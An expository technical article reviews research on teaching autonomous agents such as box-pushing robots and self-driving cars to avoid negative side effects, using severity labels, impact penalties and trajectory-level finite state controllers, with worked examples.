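# Learning to avoid side effects from occasional severity labels

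## Side effects, severity labels and the oracle that gives them

An autonomous agent, such as a robot or a self-driving car, usually plans with a model that describes the situations it can meet, the effects of its actions and what counts as success. Designers build the model around the task and tend to leave out details irrelevant to it, so an agent can do its job exactly as specified and still cause harm. Planning researchers call this kind of harm a negative side effect (NSE). One way to reduce NSEs is to have someone label a sample of the agent's behaviour as harmless, mildly harmful or severely harmful, and to have the agent learn from those labels what to avoid.

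Two examples recur in this work. In one, a robot has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible, and the quickest route crosses a rug, which the box dirties. In the other, a car has to reach its destination as quickly as possible, and driving fast through puddles splashes people nearby. Neither agent has malfunctioned. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) study both examples in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*. As they point out, the robot's model contains everything it needs to minimise the time the task takes, but the designer overlooked the rug.

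### What the model contains and what it leaves out

Such a model is usually a Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$; a set of actions $A$; a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$; a reward $r(s,a)$; a distribution over starting states; and a discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions in each state. Following it from start to finish yields a trajectory, $\tau = (s_0, a_1, s_1, \dots, a_H, s_H)$. The policy's value, $V(\pi)$, is the average discounted sum of rewards it earns, and planning means looking for the policy with the highest value, $V^*$.

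Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues assign costs (negative rewards) to the actions in both examples in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*. The room is a 15 by 15 grid. A state records where the robot and the box are, whether the robot is pushing, and whether the floor is rug or plain. Every move costs 1, picking up the box costs 2 and wrapping it in a protective sheet costs 5. For the car, a slow move costs 2 and a fast one costs 1. A planner that minimises these costs will drive the car fast through every puddle on its route and will never wrap the box.

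The model's state includes the rug, but the model assigns no extra penalty for crossing it. A poorer model might also leave the rug out of the state, which is worse because the agent then has no feature to associate with the harm. Learning from feedback worked less well in both tasks when Saisubramanian and colleagues removed surface type from the features the robot learned from, and puddles and pedestrians from those the car learned from.

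More careful design would prevent some side effects, but not all. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, explains that side effects are hard to foresee, agents end up in places unlike the ones where they were tested, and people differ in what they mind. In Florida, a robot vacuum cleaner ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house as it kept cleaning. In South Korea, another caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a hazard that was discovered only after the product reached Asia. Much of the research focuses on side effects that don't stop the agent from finishing its task and are serious enough to need attention, but not so serious that the maker has to withdraw the product.

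### Severity categories

Srivastava and colleagues define severity by dividing all the complete trajectories an agent could produce into $K$ categories, so that each trajectory belongs to exactly one. One category is "none", and their experiments add "mild" and "severe". A trajectory with several kinds of harm generally takes the label of the worst. A car that repeatedly splashes an empty pavement and then splashes one pedestrian is therefore labelled "severe", as is a car that soaks five pedestrians. The label doesn't record how many times a harm occurred unless someone adds a category for that.

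These sets contain too many trajectories to write out in full, even for a simple condition such as driving fast through at least $k$ puddles. The agent instead gets a sample of labeled trajectories.

Some harm depends only on a single state and action. In the experiments of Saisubramanian and colleagues, pushing the box over one type of surface is severe and over another mild, whatever the robot did before. Srivastava and colleagues also test a history-dependent version ("non-Markovian" in the papers), where dirtying 1 to 25% of the rug is mild and dirtying more than 25% is severe, so severity depends on the whole trajectory rather than on any single push. Their rule for the car combines both kinds. One fast pass through a puddle beside a pedestrian makes the whole trajectory severe, while splashing with nobody near counts as mild only if it takes up more than a quarter of the route.

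Severity can depend on the order of events as well as their number. *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (Low, Kumar and Sanner, 2023) simulates heating a building where, unknown to the designer, one room houses servers and should stay below 21°C. A single timestep above the limit is harmless, two or three in a row are mild, and four or more in a row are severe. Four timesteps above the limit would therefore count as harmless if no two were consecutive.

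History dependence comes from how the model defines the state as well as from the harm itself. If the robot's state includes a record of which rug cells are already dirty, severity depends only on the present state. But 20 rug cells can be clean or dirty in more than a million combinations, and the number of states can grow by that factor. The designer also often learns of the harm only after deployment, and so does not know beforehand which record to keep.

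A side effect is avoidable in a given environment if some policy completes the task without ever causing it. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) observe that if a rug covers the entire floor, the robot has no clean route and a better policy cannot help. They propose that a person rearrange the room. But the available actions matter as much as the layout. A robot with a protective sheet can cross a fully carpeted room without leaving dirt, and a car that can slow down can pass any puddle without splashing. These actions may take longer than the user is willing to wait.

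### Who gives the labels

Papers in this area call the source of the labels an oracle. It can be a person who watches the agent, or a program that applies a rule hidden from the agent. The oracle may judge single actions or entire trajectories, and some forms of feedback are more informative than others.

Most of the experiments use a program to give the labels, partly because they need so many. Saisubramanian and colleagues allowed up to 7,000 queries. Low and colleagues used close to 200,000 labelled trajectories for the heating task and as many for a navigation task. At ten seconds a judgement, a person would need more than 550 hours to label one such set. A program also makes scoring possible, because the hidden rule gives the right answer for any trajectory and researchers can count how often the finished policy does harm. Srivastava and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of each policy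 to do this. In *TraCeS*, a method for learning from accept/reject labels, Low, Gong and Kumar (2025) derived their labels from a cost that the simulator computes and the learner never observes. They also ran a small study with human feedback.

A hidden rule that switches from mild to severe at exactly 25% of the rug is much sharper than any rule a person would apply. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) explicitly assume that any feedback given is immediate and accurate, whereas Saisubramanian and colleagues warn in their survey that real feedback is expensive and may be biased, late or both. Results with a simulated oracle are therefore best read as a measure of how well a method recovers a clean rule, not of how well it handles label errors.

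Asking for a severity category instead of a numerical penalty spares the person from having to say how many seconds of delay a dirty rug is worth, when the two have no common unit. Saisubramanian and colleagues think it is often unrealistic to expect exact penalties for randomly chosen actions. A fixed penalty also can't account for context. In the driving example in *TraCeS*, leaving the lane may be fine at low speed to avoid an obstacle but unacceptable at high speed on a clear road, so no fixed penalty per second off the lane fits both cases. A person who watches the drive can still say whether it was acceptable.

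Some methods still turn severity labels into numbers. In Anand and Saisubramanian's simulated house, breaking a vase on carpet is mild and breaking one on a hard floor is severe, and their method converts "none", "mild" and "severe" into penalties of 0, 5 and 10. The person writing the program, rather than the person giving labels, therefore decides that severe harm is twice as bad as mild harm.

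### Three ways in which labels can be sparse

"Sparse" covers three different shortages in this literature, and a project can suffer from one without the others.

There may be few labelled trajectories. Srivastava and colleagues trained on 75 trajectories in the box task and 300 in the driving task, a tiny fraction of the number Low and colleagues used for heating and navigation. With so few examples, a learner can easily pick up a pattern that appears in the sample only by chance.

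A long trajectory may get only one label, and an "unacceptable" label at the end does not show which step caused it. Labels at intermediate points narrow the search. In an example from *TraCeS*, a trajectory is acceptable at step 20 but unacceptable at step 40, so the first violation happened in steps 21 to 40. This inference assumes that later good behaviour cannot undo a violation.

Severe cases may be rare. Saisubramanian and colleagues note in their survey that some side effects are rare across all uses of a product but frequent in a small subset of them. The benchmarks hardly test this. In the history-dependent box task of Srivastava and colleagues, the policy that ignored side effects caused severe harm in about 95% of runs and mild harm in about 2%. In the driving task, it caused severe harm in every run. Anyone labelling that behaviour quickly sees many severe cases, whereas someone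 watching vacuum cleaners in ordinary homes might wait years to see one catch a sleeper's hair.

Collecting more trajectories helps with the first shortage, but it is a slow way to find the harmful step in a long trajectory. Where severe harm is rare, most of the new labels will be "none".

### Collecting, learning and replanning

The methods share a three-step loop, which Saisubramanian et al. and Srivastava et al. describe in nearly the same way. The agent first collects labels for some of its behaviour. It then fits a severity model, a function that predicts the labels of behaviour the oracle has not judged. Finally, it plans again using these predictions. Some methods run the loop once, but *TraCeS* repeats it because a new policy produces new kinds of trajectory, and the old labels may be of little use for predicting their severity.

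The last step needs a statement of what the agent should now aim for. A constrained Markov decision process provides one: maximise reward while keeping one or more expected costs below set limits. For severity labels the problem takes this general form:

$$\max_{\pi}\; V(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^* - V(\pi)\le \zeta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[\text{label}(\tau)=c\big]\le \alpha_c\ \text{ for every harmful category } c.$$

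Here $V^*$ is the best value the agent could reach if it ignored side effects, and the slack $\zeta$ is how much of that value it may give up. The tolerance $\alpha_c$ caps how often harm of category $c$ may occur. A user might set it to 0 for severe harm and 0.05 for mild harm, which allows at most one mildly harmful run in twenty. The user still has to choose numbers, but a frequency is easier to think about than a numerical penalty for dirtying a rug.

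Srivastava and colleagues use both constraints and discount harm by when it occurs, so harm late in a run counts for somewhat less. Low and colleagues drop the slack and only cap the harm; in their heating and navigation tasks, they required at least 95% of trajectories to be free of it. With accept/reject labels, the second constraint requires the probability of acceptance to be at least $d$, which *TraCeS* sets to 0.9 in its main experiments. With only one harmful category, this is the same constraint as before, with $\alpha = 1 - d$.

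In every version, the planner has to replace the true label in the formula with the severity model's prediction, because the oracle has not seen the trajectories that the new policy will produce. If the predictions are wrong, a policy that satisfies the constraint during planning can still violate it in the actual environment.

### Penalties that need no labels

Older methods, known as impact penalties, need no oracle and penalise the agent for changing the world, whatever the change. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) introduced relative reachability, which compares the state after an action with the state that doing nothing would have produced, and penalises the average loss in how easily the agent can reach other states. Breaking a vase, for example, puts every state with an intact vase out of reach. Attainable utility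 preservation penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals, which can be randomly generated. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested it in SafeLife, a large grid game. With default settings on one type of level, the agent kept 98% of the reward of an agent without the penalty and caused just over half as many side effects. With a much heavier penalty, it stopped moving. The idea remains a point of reference for work on language-model agents, such as *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). The weakness of impact penalties is that they also penalise changes people want. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and Krakovna and colleagues rely on the task reward being large enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking them. This works for changes the task requires, but a welcome change that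 earns no reward is still penalised. Saisubramanian and colleagues raise a form of this objection, as do Schimpf and Fluri in a critique on the Alignment Forum. Impact penalties can also miss unwelcome changes. If the robot's states do not include dirt, a penalty computed from those states cannot detect a dirty rug.

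## Labels on single actions

The simplest severity model gives every action in every state its own penalty, and the agent avoids harm by choosing a route with a low total penalty. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this approach in a 2022 study. They write the penalty as $R_N(s,a)$ and keep it separate from the task reward, so that new labels about rugs can't change the part of the model that deals with pushing boxes. In their experiments, the true penalty is 0 for a harmless action, 5 for a mildly harmful one and 10 for a severely harmful one. The agent doesn't know these penalties at first, and the study compares six ways of getting them.

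### Six sources of labels

In a random query, the agent picks a state and an action at random, never the same pair twice, and asks the oracle about it. The oracle sees only that one situation, for example the robot pushing the box while on a rug, and answers with the exact penalty, which the agent stores unchanged. Saisubramanian and colleagues treat this as an ideal case.

Approval uses the same random pairs, but the oracle only says whether the action is acceptable. The agent records 0 for an approved action and a fixed number $k$ for a disapproved one. The study sets $k$ to 10, the largest penalty in the problem. A strict oracle disapproves of any harm, while a lenient one disapproves only of severe harm. For three actions with true penalties of 0, 5 and 10, the agent records 0, 10 and 10 under strict approval and 0, 0 and 10 under lenient approval. Even a yes or no may be hard to give,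 because a single action shows little of what the agent is doing overall.

With corrections, the oracle watches the agent carry out its original policy, which ignores side effects, and interrupts when it sees an unacceptable action. The oracle then names an acceptable action for that state, or the least harmful one if they all do harm. The agent records 0 for every action the oracle lets pass. After an interruption, it records 0 for the named action and 10 for all the others in that state. For a car that can choose between four directions and two speeds, one interruption therefore yields one 0 and seven 10s. Some of those 10s will be wrong, because when turning left slowly is acceptable, going straight slowly often is too.

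In a demonstration, a person performs the whole task from start to goal, and the agent compares each step with what its own policy would have done in the same state. The agent records a severity label of 0 where the two agree and 10 for its own action where they differ, on the assumption that the person was avoiding something. It uses the demonstration only to guess which of its own actions do harm, not to copy the person. The guess is wrong whenever the agent's action was also harmless and the person simply chose a different one. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) had already used the same comparison in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* and called this error "action mismatch noise".

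Exploration needs no human feedback during learning. The agent follows its original policy but, with some probability (0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 in the study), tries a random action instead, and it receives the exact penalty for each action. Experimenting on real pedestrians would be dangerous, so the study uses a simulator, where a designer must already have assigned numbers to the harm. The budget is the number of task runs rather than the number of questions.

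### When every route does some harm

Strict approval merges mild and severe harm into a single "no", but the agent often doesn't need to distinguish them. If a clean route exists and fits within the slack, its total is 0 and every harmful route's total is more than 0, so the agent takes the clean route.

Problems arise when every route has side effects. In a hypothetical room, the robot can push the box along three routes, all within the time slack. The planner picks the route with the lowest recorded penalty and uses time only to break ties.

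| Route | Harmful cells crossed | Steps | True penalty | Strict approval | Lenient approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 severe | 14 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 3 mild | 18 | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| C | 5 mild | 16 | 25 | 50 | 0 |

With exact penalties, the robot takes route B. With strict approval, it takes route A and does severe harm, because three mild cells now count for more than two severe ones. With lenient approval, routes B and C tie at 0, and the robot takes C because it is quicker, although C has the highest true penalty of the three routes. Lenient approval keeps the robot off the severe cells, but it can cause mild harm even in rooms with a clean route, because a shorter route over a mildly harmful surface also scores 0 and the robot takes the shorter one.

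Anand and Saisubramanian test an obvious fix they call annotated approval, in which the oracle also gives the severity of the harm whenever it disapproves. The recorded values are then 0, 5 and 10 again.

### Filling in the unlabelled pairs

The agent needs a penalty for every pair it might meet, including those the oracle never judged. Saisubramanian and colleagues predict the missing penalties with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the labelled pairs. Each tree groups pairs by their features, such as whether the robot is pushing the box, and predicts the average penalty of the labelled pairs in each group. The researchers try random combinations of settings for the forest, fitting each one on two thirds of the labels and testing it on the remaining third, in rotation. They keep the combination with the smallest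 mean squared error.

In the box task the forest uses two features, whether the robot is pushing the box and what surface it is on. In the driving task it uses three: speed, puddle and pedestrian. Neither list includes location, so a rug in the far corner gets the same prediction as a rug beside the starting point. Two pushing states and three surface types give only six combinations, and the three driving features give eight, so the forest has little left to learn once the oracle has labelled a few examples of each.

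Leaving out location also lets a severity model carry over to new layouts. In an earlier version of the driving experiment, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (*Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, 2020) trained the agent on one grid and tested it on five others with different starting points, goals, puddles and pedestrians. All of this depends on someone choosing features that correlate with the harm.

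Because the forest predicts a number, conflicting labels for the same features produce a prediction between them. If a quarter of the labels for pushing on plain floor are 10 and the rest are 0, the prediction will be about 2.5. This reduces the effect of false 10s from corrections and demonstrations, but the robot will still go slightly out of its way to avoid plain floor. Anand and Saisubramanian have their forest predict a category, which they then convert to a penalty. With the same labels, their forest would usually predict "none", which would remove the false penalty. But it would also usually predict "none" for a real hazard that the oracle had missed three times out of four.

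### What the experiments found

Saisubramanian and colleagues ran both tasks on 15 by 15 grids, with five layouts each. They gave the agent up to 7,000 queries and averaged the harm over 100 trials of planning and acting. For comparison, they included an agent that makes no queries and one that has all the true penalties from the start.

When a route without side effects existed, random queries and strict approval substantially reduced the harm within about 500 labels. Lenient approval did less well because it gives no information about mild harm. Corrections needed the fewest labels. Demonstrations worked better than no labels, but adding more did not always reduce the harm further. Exploration worked after a reasonable number of runs, and how often the agent tried a random action made little difference.

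These budgets measure the number of labels, not the effort of giving them, so the source that needs the fewest labels may not take the least work. If each judgement takes ten seconds, 500 approvals take under an hour and a half, and 7,000 take more than 19 hours. A person giving corrections may speak up only a few times but has to watch every step. Saisubramanian and colleagues doubt that this constant oversight is feasible in many settings, and they consider demonstrations easier to give.

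The researchers also tested a version of relative reachability, the impact penalty described earlier, adapted to use a model of harm learned from random queries. It performed poorly at every budget. With a perfect model of harm it did much better, and sometimes came close to the agent that had all the penalties. Errors in the learned model seem to have caused the poor performance, at least in this adapted version.

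For the box task, the researchers also built layouts in which every path to the goal crosses a harmful surface. No amount of slack allows a clean route there, so they set the slack at 15% of the expected task cost. Strict approval got worse, as expected from the invented room above. Demonstrations now did as well as the other sources, but it isn't obvious why. The driving task has no such version, because the car can always slow down. When no route is clean, people can also rearrange the environment, as Saisubramanian and Zilberstein propose. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) uses such rearrangements as feedback to teach a robot arm what to avoid.

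The follow-up by Anand and Saisubramanian supports most of this. Corrections again needed the least feedback, demonstrations were less effective, and approval needed more samples. They also found that combining formats generally helped, though the best order varied by task, so their method lets the agent choose the format as it learns. However, annotated approval performed about the same as plain approval, even though two of their tasks had unavoidable harm, where severity should matter most. Severity labels only change the agent's choice when one route has more harm but it is mild, and another has less harm but it is severe. Perhaps their layouts rarely included that choice.

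Demonstrations can work well in other settings. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments, with 10,000 labelled items of each kind. The agents had to learn whole tasks, such as making a simulated body walk, rather than only what to avoid. Judgements about groups of similar states and actions generally gave the best results, but demonstrations came first in a swimming task. The study treated each demonstration as better than random behaviour, which is a safer inference than treating every departure from it as harmful. Some of the weakness of demonstrations in the side-effect studies may therefore come from the rule that turns them into penalties.

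### Where the labels fall

The sources also differ in which parts of the environment their labels cover. Saisubramanian and colleagues counted how often each source led to a label in each region of the driving task. Random queries and approval had the broadest coverage. Corrections follow the agent's own route, and demonstrations follow the person's. Exploration had the narrowest coverage, mostly close to the original route, because the agent starts each run there. Saisubramanian and colleagues argue this is often enough, because the states along that route tend to be the ones the task depends on.

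With demonstrations, the bias works against learning to avoid side effects. In the box task, the surface feature describes the cell the robot is on. A careful demonstrator never pushes the box onto the rug, so no label combines the features "pushing" and "rug". On the last clean cell before the rug, the demonstrator turns aside where the agent's policy would have gone straight. The agent records a 10 and assigns it to pushing on plain floor. More demonstrations by the same person add more labels like this, which would explain why a larger budget didn't always help.

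Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured a similar bias in a game where a player moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. They trained an agent on good fruit only, then added bad fruit that it could not tell apart from the good. A skilled demonstrator moves away from bad fruit early, so demonstrations contain few states close to it. An agent being corrected heads straight for the bad fruit until the oracle stops it, which produces labels for states near the fruit.

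They then trained models to predict where the agent would go wrong, and scored them with F1, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect predictions. When the oracle accepted only the best action, models trained on feedback about randomly chosen states scored 0.99 on states the feedback had not covered, compared with 0.46 for corrections and between 0.45 and 0.48 for demonstrations. With a more lenient oracle, the score for corrections rose to 0.52, while the scores for demonstrations fell to between 0.15 and 0.27. A lenient oracle lets the agent get close to the danger before interrupting, whereas a strict one interrupts as soon as the agent leaves the best course, so the agent gets no closer than a demonstrator would.

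These scores can be consistent with the later finding that corrections were the most efficient source, because Saisubramanian and colleagues measured the harm that the finished policy does, and a model can predict badly overall and still help the agent avoid harm. Ramakrishnan and colleagues saw this when they let the agent ask for help wherever the model predicted an error. With the lenient oracle, the model trained on raw demonstration mismatches predicted poorly, yet the agent did well because it asked for help almost everywhere it differed from the demonstrator. When the oracle reviewed those mismatches and marked the harmless ones as acceptable, the labels became more accurate but the agent did worse, because it now moved confidently towards bad fruit, into states that no demonstration had covered.

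### Harm that is not a sum of penalties

In all six sources, each penalty applies to a single state and action, and the planner adds the penalties up. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't handle harm that can't be expressed as such a sum.

The rug rule from the history-dependent box task is an example. On a rug of 20 cells, dirtying up to five is mild and dirtying six or more is severe. If each dirty cell costs 5, two cells already cost 10, as much as severe harm, though the rule calls them mild. A lower charge doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one route always dirties five cells, while another dirties one cell half the time and nine cells the other half, because the robot sometimes slips. If every rug cell carries the same charge $p$, the expected penalties are equal:

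$$5p = \tfrac{1}{2}(1p) + \tfrac{1}{2}(9p).$$

The first route never does severe harm and the second does it in half of all runs, but no value of $p$ distinguishes them. Order causes a similar problem. In the heating task of Low and colleagues, a fixed charge for each timestep above the limit gives the same total whether those timesteps are consecutive or scattered. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves more generally that, for each of three ways of specifying what an agent should do, there are environments with tasks that no reward on single states and actions can express.

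Experiments support the point less clearly than the arithmetic does. Srivastava and colleagues trained the single-action method on approval labels and ran it on their history-dependent tasks. It did severe harm in 94 to 95% of box runs and 94 to 99% of driving runs, hardly better than a policy that ignored side effects. But even when the harm did depend on single actions and the method had the true penalties, it caused harm in about 97% of box runs and in every driving run. Srivastava and colleagues attribute this to how its planner divides the slack among states. The failures on the history-dependent tasks therefore can't be attributed to the labels alone, and the example of the two routes over the rug is a better argument for labelling whole trajectories.

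## Learning to predict severity from whole trajectories

A severity model for whole trajectories has to assign a single category to a sequence of any length. It updates a summary of the trajectory at every step and converts the final summary into a category. Srivastava and colleagues keep the summary in a finite state controller, a small machine that is always in one of a few nodes. Low and colleagues use a recurrent neural network, which stores the summary as a list of numbers.

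### The controller

A controller for the driving task might use one node for "no splashes yet", another for "one splash" and so on. It begins in a start node $u_s$. It reads the trajectory one step at a time, and after each step it either moves to another node or stays where it is. When the trajectory ends, it moves to a terminal node $u_\perp$ and outputs a category.

The controller receives a short list of true-or-false features for each step, rather than the raw state and action. This list is the observation, $\sigma$, and it is produced by a labelling function, which is unrelated to the severity labels. Srivastava and colleagues use four features for the car: whether it is in a puddle with pedestrians nearby, whether it is in a puddle with nobody nearby, whether it is going fast, and whether it has reached its goal. Driving fast through a puddle beside a pedestrian, before reaching the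 goal, gives (true, false, true, false). Four features allow 16 observations, but the two puddle features can't both be true, so only 12 can occur.

Two tables of probabilities determine what the controller does:

- $\delta(n\mid m,\sigma)$ is the probability that it moves to node $n$ when it is in node $m$ and reads observation $\sigma$.
- $\omega(c\mid m,\sigma)$ is the probability that it outputs category $c$ when it moves from node $m$ to the terminal node on reading $\sigma$.

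The design resembles a reward machine, which Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Reward Machines* as a way to write down rewards that depend on history. In their office example, the machine changes node when the agent picks up coffee, and the agent earns a reward for reaching the office only after that. A programmer who knows the task can write such a machine by hand, but nobody knows the severity rule in advance, so the agent has to learn its controller from labelled trajectories.

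The controller outputs only an empty symbol, $\rho$, until it reaches the terminal node, because an earlier label could be wrong. For example, splashing counts as mild only if it occurs on more than 25% of the route. A car that splashes in two of its first four steps is at 50%, but if it then drives 16 clear steps, its share falls to 10% and the trajectory is harmless. A single splash beside a pedestrian, however, makes the whole trajectory severe, and the controller can store that fact in a node until the end. The controller outputs the label on reaching the terminal node and then returns to the empty symbol, so each trajectory gets exactly one label. Where harm depends on single actions, the nodes can instead output a category at every step.

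### Features that someone has to choose

Srivastava and colleagues assume that the labelling function is given as part of the problem, and their method relies heavily on it. As with the features for single actions, leaving out location lets the controller apply what it learned in one place to the rest of the map.

The controller also can't use anything the features leave out. Suppose the designer had merged the two puddle features into one. A splash beside a pedestrian and a splash on an empty street would then give the same observation, and two trajectories with identical observations could have the labels "severe" and "none". No choice of $\delta$ and $\omega$ can separate them. At best, the controller outputs each category as often as it occurs among such trajectories. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) states the general condition for reward machines,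 which is that the labelling function has to keep enough of the history to determine the reward.

This requirement is awkward for side effects, because the agent needs labels precisely for the harms the designer didn't foresee. It matters less once someone has noticed the harm. A person who has seen pedestrians get splashed can name puddles, pedestrians and speed as relevant, even if they couldn't say how much splashing is too much. But in Low and colleagues' heating task, the designer doesn't know about the server room, so nobody would think to add a feature for its temperature passing 21°C.

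*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) learns the labelling function and the reward machine together, so it doesn't need hand-made features. It looks for pairs of trajectories that must lead to different nodes, then searches for features and transitions that keep every such pair apart. Adapting the method from reward machines to severity labels would take further work.

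### Estimating moves that nobody observed

Each training example is a trajectory and its category. Srivastava and colleagues collected their trajectories by running the agent's original policy with occasional random actions. The labelling function turns a trajectory into observations $\sigma_0,\dots,\sigma_T$, and the controller has to end in the terminal node for the trajectory's category $c$.

If we knew which nodes the controller visited, we could estimate $\delta(n\mid m,\sigma)$ by dividing the number of moves from $m$ to $n$ on reading $\sigma$ by the number of times the controller read $\sigma$ in node $m$. But the nodes are part of the model and don't appear in the data. Expectation-maximisation, a standard method for data with missing parts, uses the current probabilities to estimate how often each move happened, then computes new probabilities as if those estimates were real counts.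 It repeats these two steps, and no round makes the training labels less probable overall.

The estimates come from one pass forwards through the trajectory and one pass backwards. The forward pass computes $\mu_m(t)$, the probability of being in node $m$ after step $t$ given the observations so far. The backward pass starts at the label and computes $\beta_m(t)$, the probability that a controller in node $m$ after step $t$ will go on to end with the correct category:

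$$\mu_m(t+1)=\sum_n \mu_n(t)\,\delta(m\mid n,\sigma_{t+1}),\qquad \beta_m(t)=\sum_n \delta(n\mid m,\sigma_{t+1})\,\beta_n(t+1).$$

The forward pass starts from $\mu_m(0)=\delta(m\mid u_s,\sigma_0)$ and the backward pass from $\beta_m(T-1)=\delta(u_\perp\mid m,\sigma_T)\,\omega(c\mid m,\sigma_T)$. Together they give the probability that the controller moved from $m$ to $n$ at a particular step, given the whole trajectory and its label:

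$$\xi_{mn}(t)=\frac{\mu_m(t)\,\delta(n\mid m,\sigma_{t+1})\,\beta_n(t+1)}{\sum_{o,p}\mu_o(t)\,\delta(p\mid o,\sigma_{t+1})\,\beta_p(t+1)}.$$

Summing $\xi_{mn}(t)$ over every step with observation $\sigma$ in every trajectory gives the expected number of moves from $m$ to $n$ on $\sigma$. Dividing this by the expected number of times the controller read $\sigma$ in node $m$ gives the new $\delta(n\mid m,\sigma)$. The new $\omega(c\mid m,\sigma)$ is the expected number of trajectories with label $c$ that ended with the controller reading $\sigma$ in node $m$, divided by the expected number with any label that ended that way.

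The two passes avoid listing every path through the nodes, of which there could be more than $10^{27}$ with eight nodes and 30 steps. Srivastava (2023), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects*, the thesis that accompanies the paper, gives the running time of the passes as $R M^2 T$ for $R$ trajectories of length $T$ and $M$ nodes, or about 2,000 operations per trajectory in this case.

### One round by hand

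Under a hypothetical rule, two or more splashes are mild and fewer are harmless. A controller for this rule needs a start node, a terminal node and three nodes in between, numbered 0, 1 and 2 for the splashes so far, where 2 means two or more. The observations are clear, splash and goal.

A fully trained controller moves up one node at each splash until it reaches node 2, and stays where it is at each clear step. When it reads "clear, splash, clear, splash, goal", it goes from the start node to node 0, moves to node 1, stays there, moves to node 2, and enters the terminal node with the output "mild".

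Now suppose the controller is only partly trained. In nodes 0 and 1, a splash moves it up with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves it in place. At the goal it outputs "mild" with probability 0.1 from node 0, 0.2 from node 1 and 0.5 from node 2, and otherwise outputs "none". All its other moves are already correct. The same trajectory, labelled "mild", could have taken four paths:

| Nodes after the two splashes | Probability of path | Probability of "mild" | Product | Share of total | Moves from 0 to 1 | Splashes read in node 0 |
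| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, then 0 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, then 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, then 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, then 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The four paths were equally likely before the label, but the path that counts both splashes now has half the weight. Weighting the last two columns by the shares gives 0.9 expected moves from node 0 to node 1, and 1.3 expected splashes read in node 0. The new probability of moving up is

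$$\delta(1\mid 0,\text{splash})=\frac{0.9}{1.3}\approx 0.69.$$

With this trajectory alone, the controller would also learn to output "mild" from every node, because the training data would contain no other label. Adding a trajectory with one splash and the label "none" corrects that. Its expected counts are 0.47 moves from node 0 to node 1 and one splash read in node 0, so the pooled estimate is $1.37/2.3\approx 0.60$. The probability of outputting "mild" becomes 0.16 from node 0, 0.46 from node 1 and 1 from node 2.

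Node 1 has moved away from its correct value of 0, but the controller as a whole has improved. The probability of the correct label rises from 0.25 to 0.64 for the first trajectory and falls from 0.85 to 0.66 for the second, so the probability of getting both right doubles from 0.21 to 0.42. Determining what node 1 means would take more rounds and more trajectories.

The starting probabilities in this example already favor the correct solution. In real training they start out random, because nodes with identical starting values would receive identical counts and stay identical. A bad start can lead to a poor controller that further rounds don't improve. Srivastava therefore trained from ten random starts, stopping each run when the objective changed by no more than 0.005, and kept the controller with the best accuracy on the test trajectories. The probabilities of returning to the start node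 and of leaving the terminal node stay fixed at zero.

### How far a controller can count

The number of nodes limits what a controller can remember. The rule "severe after four splashes" needs one node for each count from zero to four. The rule "mild above 25% of the route" has no fixed splash limit, because the number of splashes allowed grows with the route's length.

No finite controller with fixed moves can apply the 25% rule to routes of every length. Suppose one with $N$ nodes could, and take $N+1$ routes that begin with $1, 2, \dots, N+1$ splashes. There are more routes than nodes, so two of them, with $a$ and $b$ splashes where $a < b$, leave the controller in the same node. Now extend both routes by $3a$ clear steps. The first has splashes in $a$ of $4a$ steps, exactly 25%, so it is harmless. The second has splashes in $b$ of $b+3a$ steps, more than 25%, so it is mild. But the controller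 gives both the same label, because it receives the same observations from the same node.

Making a finite controller's transitions random doesn't remove the limit. By a classical theorem on probabilistic automata, a deterministic finite machine can make the same choices if the controller's probability of a given label always stays at least some fixed distance from the cut-off for choosing it. Toro Icarte and colleagues state the same limit for reward machines, which can't keep an unlimited count of visits to a state.

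An exact controller for the 25% rule exists on a bounded grid, but it is larger than the ones in the experiments. Crossing a 15 by 15 grid from corner to corner takes at least 28 moves. Consider sequences of up to 28 steps that begin with 0 to 19 clear steps. For any two of these beginnings, some shared ending puts one sequence above 25% and leaves the other at or below it. An exact controller with fixed transitions between nodes therefore needs at least 20 nodes to handle every such sequence. Srivastava and colleagues tried four to nine nodes and chose seven for driving, the smallest number that predicted well enough on their test trajectories.

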